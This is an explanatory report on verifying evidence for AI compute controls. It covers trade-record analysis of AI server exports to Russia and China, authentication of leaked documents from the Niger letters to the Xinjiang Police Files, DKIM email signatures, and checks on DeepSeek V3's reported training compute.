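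Others have since misquoted the figures. Bloomberg reported that Shreya and Hayers together exported $434 million of high-tech goods from February 2022. *UK Sanctions Regime Expansion* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, attributes the whole amount to Hayers. Shreya's servers alone account for $300 million, so Hayers's share could be at most about $134 million. *NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India* describes all 1,111 servers as having H100 chips, although the records specified them for only 998.

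### The Megaspeed indictment

Shreya's shipments were easy to find partly because they were legal where the company declared them. A smuggler has more reason to hide the goods, as in the case against associates of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the updated indictment on 8 December 2026 in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Associated Press, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026), called this the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" against the company. No court has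 yet ruled on the allegation.

Investigators could use customs records to test some of the claims about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. American authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia kept supplying the company after putting it on an internal block list. Both could be true if the listing came before June 2025. Dated import records would show when the equipment arrived, though a delivery can follow the sale by months. Searching for Nvidia as the supplier might also miss finished servers shipped by another manufacturer.

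The records are less likely to reveal the alleged journey to China. A legitimate-looking company can import servers into Southeast Asia under their real description, then send them on as something else or without a declaration. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes American prosecutions involving relabelled goods and Southeast Asian transit points. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. A lack of declared exports of AI servers to China is therefore only weak evidence in favour of the people accused.

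A sales offer can suggest which exports to look for. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a seller that told Russian buyers it had machines ready to ship. An analyst could watch for exports of B300 servers from Malaysia, but the seller might describe the goods falsely or have no servers at all.

### From a declaration to a database

A commercial trade record passes through several hands before an analyst sees it.

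| Step | What happens | What can be lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The trader or a customs agent enters the goods, tariff code, quantity, value and parties | The description may be false or vague, and the quantity may count servers, boxes or kilograms |
| Release or leak | A customs agency publishes or sells records, or somebody passes them on without permission | Names, prices or whole months may be missing |
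| Purchase | The vendor buys the file from an agency, a local broker or another vendor | The vendor may not know or disclose where the file began |
| Cleaning | The vendor translates text, converts currencies and removes duplicates | Two identical shipments may become one, or a corrected declaration may count twice |
| Name matching | Software groups different spellings under one company | It may merge two companies or split one |
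| Sale | Subscribers search the records and download results | The vendor may hide fields, limit downloads or replace old entries |

The second step can raise legal questions. Since 2022, section 135AA of India's Customs Act has made it an offence to publish the details of a shipment unless a law requires it or the trader agrees. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics the same year. Vendors still sell shipment records for both countries. Bloomberg doesn't explain how ImportGenius and NBD obtained theirs, or whether the count of 1,111 came from Indian export declarations, Russian import declarations or both. A body that relied on such a count would need to know how the records were obtained and which declarations they came from, because the government it accused would ask about both.

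The Shreya case also shows how name matching can fail. The Treasury calls Shreya's Russian customer "Mein Chein", while Bloomberg calls it "Main Chain". The spellings probably differ because the Russian name spells the English words in Cyrillic and the Treasury transliterated it back letter by letter. An exact search for one version would miss the other. The Treasury's search tool finds approximate matches and lets users choose how close they must be, but a loose search for a name as short as I.S would return many unrelated companies.

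Registration numbers identify companies more reliably than names do. OFAC and OFSI list different numbers for Shreya and Hayers, which confirms that they are separate legal entities despite the shared address. Indian registration numbers include the year of registration, which for Shreya is 1991. Bloomberg says the company was founded in Moscow in 1995, so an analyst should check how the registered company relates to the Moscow business.

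### Why a second search may give a different answer

Tariff codes are too broad to identify AI servers. Most countries use the same six-digit codes and may add digits of their own. Code 847150 covers the processing units of computers, from office machines to the XE9680. A complete system may fall under 847149, and a circuit board carrying AI chips may count as a computer part under 847330. One analyst might search only for 847150 and another for all three codes, and both could call the results "server imports".

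Price helps distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because few ordinary servers cost $260,000. But a declaration that mixes the two can have a low average price. If it covers 20 AI servers at $260,000 each and 180 ordinary ones at $8,000, the average is $33,200. An analyst who ignored declarations with an average below $100,000 would miss all 20 AI servers.

Reporters and researchers often cannot publish the customs records behind their count, because vendors' licences typically forbid sharing them. To check the count, readers would have to buy their own subscription, and they might still get a different result. Vendors add late declarations, correct errors and regroup company names, often without announcing the changes or keeping the earlier version available. A search that returned 1,111 servers in October 2024 could return 1,130 a year later, and nobody could tell from the new total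 whether the reporters had miscounted.

American import records are also incomplete. The customs service releases information from ships' cargo lists, but importers can ask it to withhold their own and their suppliers' names and addresses. These requests last two years and are renewable. Cargo lists for aircraft are not public, and expensive servers often travel by air, so a database of American imports may miss many of these servers.

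### Comparing exporter and importer figures

Comparing one country's customs records with another's can reveal errors or false declarations, but the totals rarely match exactly even when everyone is honest. For example, country A might record exporting 100 servers to country B between April and June, while B records importing 88 from A.

| | Servers |
|---|---|
| A's exports to B | 100 |
| Left A in June but reached B in July | −15 |
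| Left A in March but reached B in April | +8 |
| Travelled through a third country, which B recorded as the sender | −5 |
| B's imports from A | 88 |

The values also differ because exporters usually declare what goods are worth when they leave the country, while many importing countries add freight and insurance. If each server is worth $250,000 when it leaves A, and transport adds 5 per cent, then A records $25 million for 100 servers and B records 88 × $262,500 = $23.1 million. B's figures show 12 per cent fewer servers but only 7.6 per cent less value.

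There are other innocent reasons for a gap:

- The two countries use different tariff codes for the same machine.
- One counts a rack as a single item and the other counts the servers inside it.
- The goods enter a free zone or customs warehouse that B leaves out of its import figures.
- The buyer returns the goods, or the exporter cancels the shipment after declaring it.
- The countries convert the price at different exchange rates.
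- One of them withholds some records as confidential.

An analyst should try to explain a gap between export and import records shipment by shipment before treating it as a sign of diversion. Even a perfect match doesn't prove the declarations were honest, because the exporter and importer can give the same false description.

Bloomberg also compared the servers entering and leaving India. Indian data showed 1,407 XE9680s arriving from Malaysia between March and August 2024. Subtracting the 1,111 exported to Russia leaves 296, which could have gone to Indian customers or stayed in a warehouse. But the records linked only 834 of the exports to Malaysia. If the others came from elsewhere, 573 of the Malaysian servers remained in India or went to another country. The import count also starts a month earlier than the export count.

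The customs records do not show how Shreya, which exported the servers to Russia, obtained them. According to Bloomberg, the shipping documents name Dell's Indian subsidiary as the company that ordered the servers from Malaysia, and another Dell subsidiary in Singapore as the supplier. Any sale within India, whether directly from Dell or through resellers, would leave no customs record. Because the model and dates match, it is likely that many of the servers Shreya exported were the ones Dell's Indian subsidiary had ordered, but only serial numbers or sales invoices could show this for a particular server.

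### Making the count checkable

The analyst should save the exact query, including every spelling, tariff code and filter. For Shreya, the query might specify "XE9680" in the description, Shreya as the exporter, Russia as the destination and dates from 1 April to 31 August 2024. The file should also state which country's declarations the analyst searched, how they treated duplicates and what day they downloaded the results. Because the vendor may later revise its records, the downloaded rows need a hash value and an outside timestamp, like any other capture.

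A second vendor's data can test the first vendor's only if the two did not buy the same broker's file. The analyst should ask each vendor about its source and compare individual declarations, since the totals can be similar even when the shipments differ. Suppose one vendor lists 1,111 servers and another lists 1,090, but only 1,060 appear in both. Together they list 1,141 distinct servers, and the finding should give the range from 1,060 to 1,141 until somebody resolves the differences.

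The accused exporter or government needs the declaration numbers, dates, quantities and descriptions to find its own copies of the declarations. An AI verification body should therefore negotiate a licence with the database vendor that lets it show these details to the accused party and any review panel, perhaps on a supervised computer if the vendor fears copying. The accused party might respond with a cancelled declaration or proof that the servers went to a hospital. If the vendor refuses, the body can use the database as a lead and ask a cooperating customs agency for certified copies of the declarations.

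## Leaked documents, from the Niger uranium letters to the Xinjiang Police Files

Customs records can show that servers crossed a border, but not what the buyer wanted them for, which a leaked memo might explain. But leaks often reach investigators as copies, from someone who wants to stay anonymous, and the government or company concerned may well call them forgeries. Investigators then have to authenticate the documents without help from the people who know most about them.

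### The Niger letters

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that seemed to record the deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep their nuclear commitments, had been asking for the evidence since September. According to a declassified memo published by the US Department of Justice, the CIA sent copies for the IAEA to the American mission in Vienna on 4 February 2003.

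Inspectors compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed. His speech appears in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

He did not list the errors, but an American commission on intelligence failures described many of them in its report (GPO). Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003) and CNN (2003) reported more.

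| In the papers | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| A letter of 10 October 2000 with the signature of the foreign minister, Allele Habibou | He had left office in 1989, and the paper came from a military government of the 1980s |
| A postmark of 28 September on the same letter | It was earlier than the letter |
| A letter from President Tandja Mamadou | The signature was an obvious fake |
| A meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" | That day was a Friday |
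| The legal basis for the sale | The provision was out of date |
| Letterheads, stamps and official titles | They contained flaws, and some people and offices had the wrong titles |

CNN's sources said the minister had been out of office for 14 years by October 2000, which would mean he left in 1986. They may have been counting from 2003, which would give 1989, the year in Prospect's account.

An IAEA official told Prospect that the check took only a few hours and that anyone using Google could have found some of the errors. The IAEA probably spent the month between the handover and the speech comparing letters and consulting the outside experts. American agencies had held the papers since October. State Department analysts doubted them that month, but the CIA kept no copies at first and did not examine them properly until about the time the IAEA did. On 11 March the CIA's *Iraq's Reported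 Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the IAEA's finding and added that Washington had expressed concern about the papers when it handed them over.

The three original intelligence reports had seemed to support the papers, and one contained a purported "verbatim text" of the agreement. The CIA later concluded that the reports were based on the same forgeries, a case of circular reporting, and withdrew them in April.

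A forged contract does not prove that Iraq never sought uranium. Tony Blair said the British claim came from "separate intelligence", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), and ElBaradei rejected only "these specific allegations". But by June 2003 the CIA no longer thought it had enough other evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. There had also been reason to doubt the documents without examining them. A French company controlled both of Niger's uranium mines and had already sold their entire output, so someone would have noticed if 500 tons had gone missing.

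### Iran's "alleged studies"

In 2005 an unnamed member state told the IAEA about a much larger collection. It contained videos and more than 1,000 pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings. The material described Iranian work on a uranium compound, on high explosives and on fitting a new payload into a missile. In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) called its information on Iran's possible weapons work "overall, credible".

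The main reason was that the documents agreed with other information on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates. More than ten member states had supplied material such as financial records and details of scientists' travel. The IAEA had also interviewed people involved and gathered publications and satellite images itself.

Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose three governments each supply a report that is twice as likely to exist if the weapons work was real. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds that the work was real by eight, but if all three governments relied on the same stolen laptop, the odds only double. The IAEA described its sources as independent, but it named neither the states nor their informants, so outsiders could not check this.

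Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged, concentrating on faults in their form and format. The confirmed names are limited evidence of authenticity, because a competent forger would use real ones. An accurate detail that no outsider could have known would be better evidence.

Iran also objected that it had not received the documents. In June 2008 ElBaradei acknowledged to the IAEA Board that the agency had much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). In September the IAEA (2008) recorded Iran's complaint that it could not prove forgery because it had been shown electronic versions but not given copies. That month ElBaradei asked the states that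 had supplied the documents to let him share them. In 2009 Iran's envoy claimed that the United States had provided no originals because it had none, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

Iran's objection about the forensic tests was reasonable, because nobody can examine ink or paper on a screen, and a scan has its own metadata, not the original file's. But Iran could still have checked the contents. ElBaradei asked it to identify which statements were true and which false, and to support its answers with records and interviews.

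In one case Iran did produce an original. The collection included a copy of a May 2003 letter from an Iranian engineering firm, with handwritten notes that linked the firm to the alleged weapons work. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) reports that Iran's envoy showed inspectors the original in January 2008, and that he said they accepted it as genuine. Iran argued that outsiders had forged the notes. The IAEA replied that the letter demonstrated a direct link between the documentation and Iran. The letter does show a link, since whoever assembled the collection must have had access to a real Iranian letter, but it does not establish who added the notes.

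Dissident Voice (2009) carried the same article, which also criticizes the IAEA for seeming unconcerned about missing security markings, even though it had rejected the Niger letters partly because of their format. The comparison is only partly fair, because the IAEA had genuine letters from Niger to compare with the suspect ones, whereas Iran controlled most of the files it would have needed for a similar check. A missing marking could be a sign of forgery or of an office's carelessness with its drafts.

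The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) supported part of the earlier account. Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisations but still denied having had a coordinated weapons programme. The IAEA concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that later work was not part of a coordinated effort. The inspectors found no sign of a nuclear fuel supply beyond what Iran had since declared, and no activity they could trace directly to bomb designs from a smuggling network.

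They also judged the process described for making uranium salts to be technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had. That could suggest a forger who knew little about Iran's programme, or a real project run by a weak team. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken tens of thousands of pages about Iran's weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Iran called those fake too.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

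Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, analysed classified files that a third party had taken from police networks in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs and other minorities. He works at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a Washington think tank. An anonymous hacker gave him the files, and he shared them with 14 news organisations, including the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

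| Test | Who did it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers | Zenz | Comparing the numbers attached to photographs with people's age and sex, other lists in the files and outside sources |
| Photograph metadata | Zenz | Checking dates and camera serial numbers, where they survived |
| Speeches and policy papers | Zenz | Comparing them with Chinese documents leaked in 2019 |
| Image forensics | Specialists consulted by the newsrooms | Looking for signs of manipulation in samples |
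| Known persons | Reporters and Uyghurs abroad | Asking relatives whether they recognised people in the photographs |
| Outside reporting | Zenz and the newsrooms | Comparing the files with public information and earlier accounts |

The forensic specialists found no sign of manipulation in the photographs they examined, and some Uyghurs recognised missing relatives. These identifications are especially useful because a forger would have needed a real picture of each person recognised. They also don't depend on trusting the hacker or Zenz.

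The identity numbers offered a way to check many people's records at once. A Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth, a digit that is odd for men and even for women, and a final check character calculated from the rest. An invented number has about a one in eleven chance of having the correct check character. A forger who knows the formula can get every check character right, but would also have to match thousands of faces to plausible ages and keep each person's details the same in every list.

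China's foreign ministry called the files "cobbled-together material" from "anti-China forces" and accused the media of spreading lies, according to DW's *China*. In the reply DW quotes, the ministry did not identify any false photograph or number, although the police could have checked the identity numbers against their own records.

Some of the checking was less independent than it looks. Zenz obtained the files and carried out several of the checks himself. The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’*, a sceptical article, quotes the journal that published the paper as saying both its reviewers had access to the metadata, but access doesn't mean they ran forensic tests. ICIJ reported that Zenz had also been one of the experts who vouched for another Xinjiang leak, the China Cables, in 2019. Two people who spoke to ICIJ's sources were certain that an official's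 signature on those papers was real, but a forger can copy a signature.

### Dates, metadata and house style

Investigators in these cases used three common methods. The simplest is to check whether a document is consistent with itself and with the calendar. A mistake is much stronger evidence of forgery than a match is of authenticity, because a forger who guesses the weekday for a date will be right one time in seven, and a careful forger will look it up. A large collection is harder to fake because every name, date and reference number has to agree with many others.

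Metadata can reveal who created a file, with what program and when. But a free tool such as ExifTool can change the dates and camera serial numbers of thousands of photographs with one command. Ordinary copying may also alter some of a file's dates. The analyst should therefore look for details that a forger may have overlooked, such as a small preview image that no longer matches the main photograph, or a program version released after the document's supposed date.

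The third method is to compare language and format with known documents from the same office and period. Chinese government documents, for example, normally put the year in their reference number inside angled brackets, 〔2018〕, which a careless forger might replace with ordinary ones. In 2017, investigators working for Pakistan's Supreme Court questioned a deed dated February 2006 because it used Calibri, a font that Microsoft did not release commercially until 2007. Test versions had circulated earlier, so the font alone did not prove forgery.

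Forgers can study published leaks too, and language models can now imitate an office's style in seconds. A good match in style is therefore weaker evidence of authenticity than it was in 2003.

### How a DKIM signature works

Emails can carry stronger evidence of authenticity because many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a system designed to make forged sender addresses easier to detect.

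1. The owner of a domain, such as company.example, creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in the domain name system, the internet's address book.
2. When an employee sends an email, the company's server computes a hash value of the body, including any attachments.
3. The server puts this hash value in a new header line, with the domain's name, a label for finding the public key and a list of the other headers it will sign. These usually include the sender, recipient, subject and date.
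4. It hashes the listed headers together with the new line, signs the result with the private key and adds the signature to the message.
5. The receiving server looks up the public key, recomputes the body's hash value and checks the signature. Apart from some changes in spacing, any alteration to the signed text makes the check fail.

An investigator can repeat the last step years later, but only with the raw message, because a printout or PDF lacks the necessary headers and exact text. If the company has since removed its public key, the investigator also needs a reliable saved copy of it.

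A valid DKIM signature proves that somebody with the domain's private key signed the text and headers it covers. If the domain's owner kept the key safe, the email almost certainly passed through the owner's server, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The investigator should check that the signing domain matches the sender's address and that the signature covers the whole body, because DKIM lets a server sign only the first part.

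The signature doesn't identify the person who sent the email or prove that its contents are true. The ICC's judges were also concerned about identifying who sent Facebook messages. Even the email's date may be wrong, since the sender's computer usually supplies it.

Anyone who steals an email provider's private signing key can write an email today, date it 2024 and give it a valid signature. If the provider publishes an old key, everyone can do this. In 2020, the cryptographer Matthew Green urged Google to publish its old keys regularly, so that thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were real.

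Once a DKIM signing key is public, a signature is convincing only if the email can be shown to have existed before the key's release. If a company publishes its old key in July, the signature on an email with a trusted timestamp from May is still convincing, but an email that first appears in August could be forged. DKIM also offers no protection against a company that plants a false email to mislead investigators, because the company holds its own key.

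### The Geedge Networks leak

In September 2025, human rights groups and newsrooms published findings from more than 100,000 leaked files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet surveillance and censorship systems to governments. According to the files, Geedge had reused equipment in Pakistan from an earlier system supplied by the Canadian company Sandvine. Amnesty International found commercial trade records of Sandvine's shipments to Pakistani companies.

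The trade records support the files because they came from outside the leak. They don't prove that Geedge took over the equipment. A well-prepared forger could have searched the same databases, but would have had to fit many such details into a very large collection without contradicting records that investigators might find later.

### Genuine pages in a misleading set

A leak can mislead even when every page is genuine. For example, engineers at the company behind the tender notice might propose a cluster of 16,000 chips in March, and the finance director might cut it to 1,600 in April. A disgruntled employee could then leak only the March email, with a valid DKIM signature. On the earlier assumptions, the cluster in that email could reach five times the hypothetical cap in ninety days, but the real plan would reach only half the cap.

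To check whether a leak is selective, investigators can look for replies that quote missing messages, missing attachments and gaps in reference numbers. They can also ask the source how they chose the files, and ask the company for the rest of the correspondence, though the company may be just as selective.

Sometimes the selection of leaked documents depends on what the source could access. Zenz found that about 23,000 people in Konasheher county, more than 12 per cent of its adults, were in some form of internment in 2018, according to ICIJ. This is strong evidence about the county, but it doesn't establish a rate for Xinjiang because the hacker did not choose Konasheher as a random sample of the region. In the case of the Iranian documents, a government opposed to Iran decided what to hand over.

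A leaker can also hide a forgery among real papers. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that hackers had altered a document stolen from the journalist David Satter before publishing it with his genuine files. The researchers had Satter's original to compare it with. Authenticating a sample of a leak doesn't authenticate the rest, so investigators need to separately check any page that an accusation depends on.

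### Protecting the source while the accused inspects the file

An accused government will probably demand the original file, as Iran did. Its experts have good reason to want the metadata and the full email headers. But these may identify the leaker, and so may small differences in wording if a company gave each employee a slightly different copy. Removing names is not enough to protect the leaker if a memo describes a meeting that only three people attended.

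Some documents are also dangerous to share. ElBaradei distinguished documents that might help someone build a weapon from those that would not, and said that releasing the latter would help the inquiry. An AI verification body could likewise release a procurement memo while withholding details of how a company trains its models.

An editor redacting a leaked file must delete the sensitive text, since a black box drawn over it may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy. Deleting text changes the file's hash value and breaks any DKIM signature that covers the deleted text, so the accused government can no longer repeat those checks on the redacted copy.

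The body can partly solve this by preparing the file before any dispute. It divides the document into paragraphs, attaches a long random number to each, and hashes each paragraph together with its number. It then combines the hash values in a Merkle tree and has the tree's root timestamped. It can later reveal some paragraphs and prove that they belonged to the original while keeping the others secret. Without the random numbers, the company could hash versions of a hidden paragraph, each with a different name from its staff list, until one matched.

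This doesn't prove that the original was genuine. For that, the body could let a neutral expert examine the raw file, check any DKIM signature and report the results without releasing the file. The accused government should have a say in choosing the expert and be able to submit questions and genuine documents for comparison.

If even this would expose the source, the body can use the memo only as a lead. It could buy satellite images of the site named in the memo and search customs records for the servers, then base any accusation on evidence it can show.

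## DeepSeek's training compute and how to record confidence in an estimate

Companies sometimes publish figures that investigators would otherwise hope to find in leaks. In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report that put the total computing time for its training at 2.788 million GPU-hours (DeepSeek, 2024). One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100 but exchange data more slowly, because Nvidia designed them to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

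Many people thought this was suspiciously low. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many. Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training logs, but they can check whether its published numbers fit together.

### Checking the arithmetic

Analysts usually estimate training compute as six operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Two of the six come from running the model on the token and four from working out how to adjust it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

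6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

There are about 10 billion seconds in 2.788 million hours, so each chip would have performed roughly 330 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of the H800's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a third is plausible. DeepSeek processed the 14.8 trillion tokens in the main phase of training, which took 2.664 million of the hours, so the speed in that phase would have been about 343 trillion operations a second.

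Most of the gap in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama comes from a tenfold difference in computation per token, since Meta trained on a similar number of tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

The same paper reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the published number. But Zhao and colleagues work for DeepSeek and may have used the same logs, or calculated one number from another. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes from outside the company and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours. However, it starts from the model dimensions DeepSeek published, so it too tests only whether the company's numbers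 are consistent.

This kind of test can expose a crude lie. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 3,000 trillion operations a second, which is beyond an H800 even in 8-bit arithmetic. The test would miss a company that understated its tokens and its hours in the same proportion. Outsiders can check V3's parameter count because DeepSeek published the model, but they can't check how many tokens it was trained on.

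The remaining doubt might not matter for a treaty, because V3's estimated compute is a third of the hypothetical 10^25 FLOP cap used earlier for the tender notice. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported, to reach that cap.

### One training run and 50,000 chips

DeepSeek states that its total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The arithmetic therefore supports a figure for one run, but it cannot be used to estimate how many chips the company had or how much compute it used for experiments.

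Much of the public dispute mixed up these questions. On 31 January 2025 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000 Hopper GPUs", Hopper being the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and a weaker chip called the H20. The firm thought that about 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. It said DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and that the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. It put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

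Both DeepSeek's figure and this estimate could be right. Twenty thousand chips running all year provide 175 million GPU-hours, enough for the reported V3 run 63 times over. Patel and colleagues objected to people treating $6 million as the full cost of the model. They did not argue that the final run used more chips than DeepSeek reported. Their estimate is harder to check than DeepSeek's figure because they present it as a belief and refer readers to a separate product for the details.

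The estimate also changed as people repeated it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", and Elon Musk replied "Obviously", according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*. But the estimate was for 50,000 Hopper chips, which include models slower than the H100. If the 30,000 chips that SemiAnalysis did not assign to a model were all H20s, which have about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, the whole stock would match the speed of about 24,500 H100s.

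### What DeepSeek and American officials said later

DeepSeek has since disclosed a little more. In May 2025 Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network used for V3 could have linked 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had limited it to just over two thousand. That figure covers one network, not everything the company owned. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, had taken 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or about $294,000 at the same price. It also disclosed that it had used older A100 chips for early experiments, so its research had used more hardware than the 2,048 H800s.

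American statements have mostly been about later models. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeated the report and noted that its sources were unnamed. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs of this before release. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond.

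Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Developers start training a model by filling it with random numbers, and the way a chip generates those numbers leaves traces in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for these traces in published models. DeepSeek's two V4 models, released in April, matched Blackwell chips, while V3 matched Hopper. The method's results agreed with the developer's account for all 24 models whose hardware was already public.

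This result is good support for the official's claim because it comes from the models rather than from an informant. It doesn't establish where the chips were, so DeepSeek might have used them outside China. The chips that started a model also need not be the ones that trained it. For V3, the result supports DeepSeek's account of which generation of chip it used, but Unemployment Labs can't tell an H800 from an H100. Its estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the V3 run depends on how many tokens DeepSeek used and how long the run lasted.

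DeepSeek's hardware may be changing again, so an analyst should keep a separate record for each model. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that, as of May 2026, DeepSeek's model documentation did not mention the Huawei chips the company had reportedly been training on. These reports do not change the estimate for V3.

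### The same figure from Nvidia's files

In January 2026 the chairman of a US House committee on China wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's help for DeepSeek. The letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cites "NVIDIA records" for the claim that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Those words are identical to a phrase in the summary of DeepSeek's own report, as is another phrase the letter quotes, about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Staff at Nvidia, which makes the H800, most likely copied both phrases from the report. The quotations therefore don't independently confirm the figure, though Nvidia's staff worked with DeepSeek and may have known the true one.

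Suppose a sceptic gives DeepSeek's figure a 10 per cent chance of being right, or odds of one to nine, and that a report giving this figure is four times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong. The sceptic now has three such reports: DeepSeek's original, the hardware paper and the House letter.

| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Three independent reports | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 9 | 88% |
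| One report, repeated three times | 1 × 4 = 4 to 9 | 31% |

Someone who counts the repeats separately will be nearly convinced by evidence that should leave them doubtful. Reports can also be partly independent. If the hardware paper had included a new check of the raw logs, it might have justified a further factor of 1.5, which would bring the probability to 40 per cent. An analyst therefore has to find out where each source got its information, and should record the answer even if it is "unknown".

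### Probability words with numbers attached

Once analysts have a probability, they have to communicate it. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the CIA official responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

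US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which gives each term a range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

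Publishing such a table isn't enough. Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences containing these terms and asked what probability each one conveyed. Without guidance, 32 per cent of the answers agreed with the directive. Letting readers open the table in a new window, or see the range by pointing at the word, made little difference. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised agreement, but only to 66 per cent. An AI verification body should print the range every time, and may do better to give a single percentage as well.

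ICD 203 distinguishes how likely a claim is to be true (probability) from how good the basis for that judgement is (confidence). An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The same analyst might put a 50 per cent chance on DeepSeek owning more than 40,000 Hopper chips, but with low confidence, because one invoice could change the estimate completely. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge "high confidence" and "likely" into one impression of certainty.

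### Grading the source and the information

A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects the quality of each one, such as its access to the facts, its motives and the age of its information. For the House letter, they would have had to say whether Nvidia had measured the GPU-hours or read about them, and that alone would probably have exposed the repetition.

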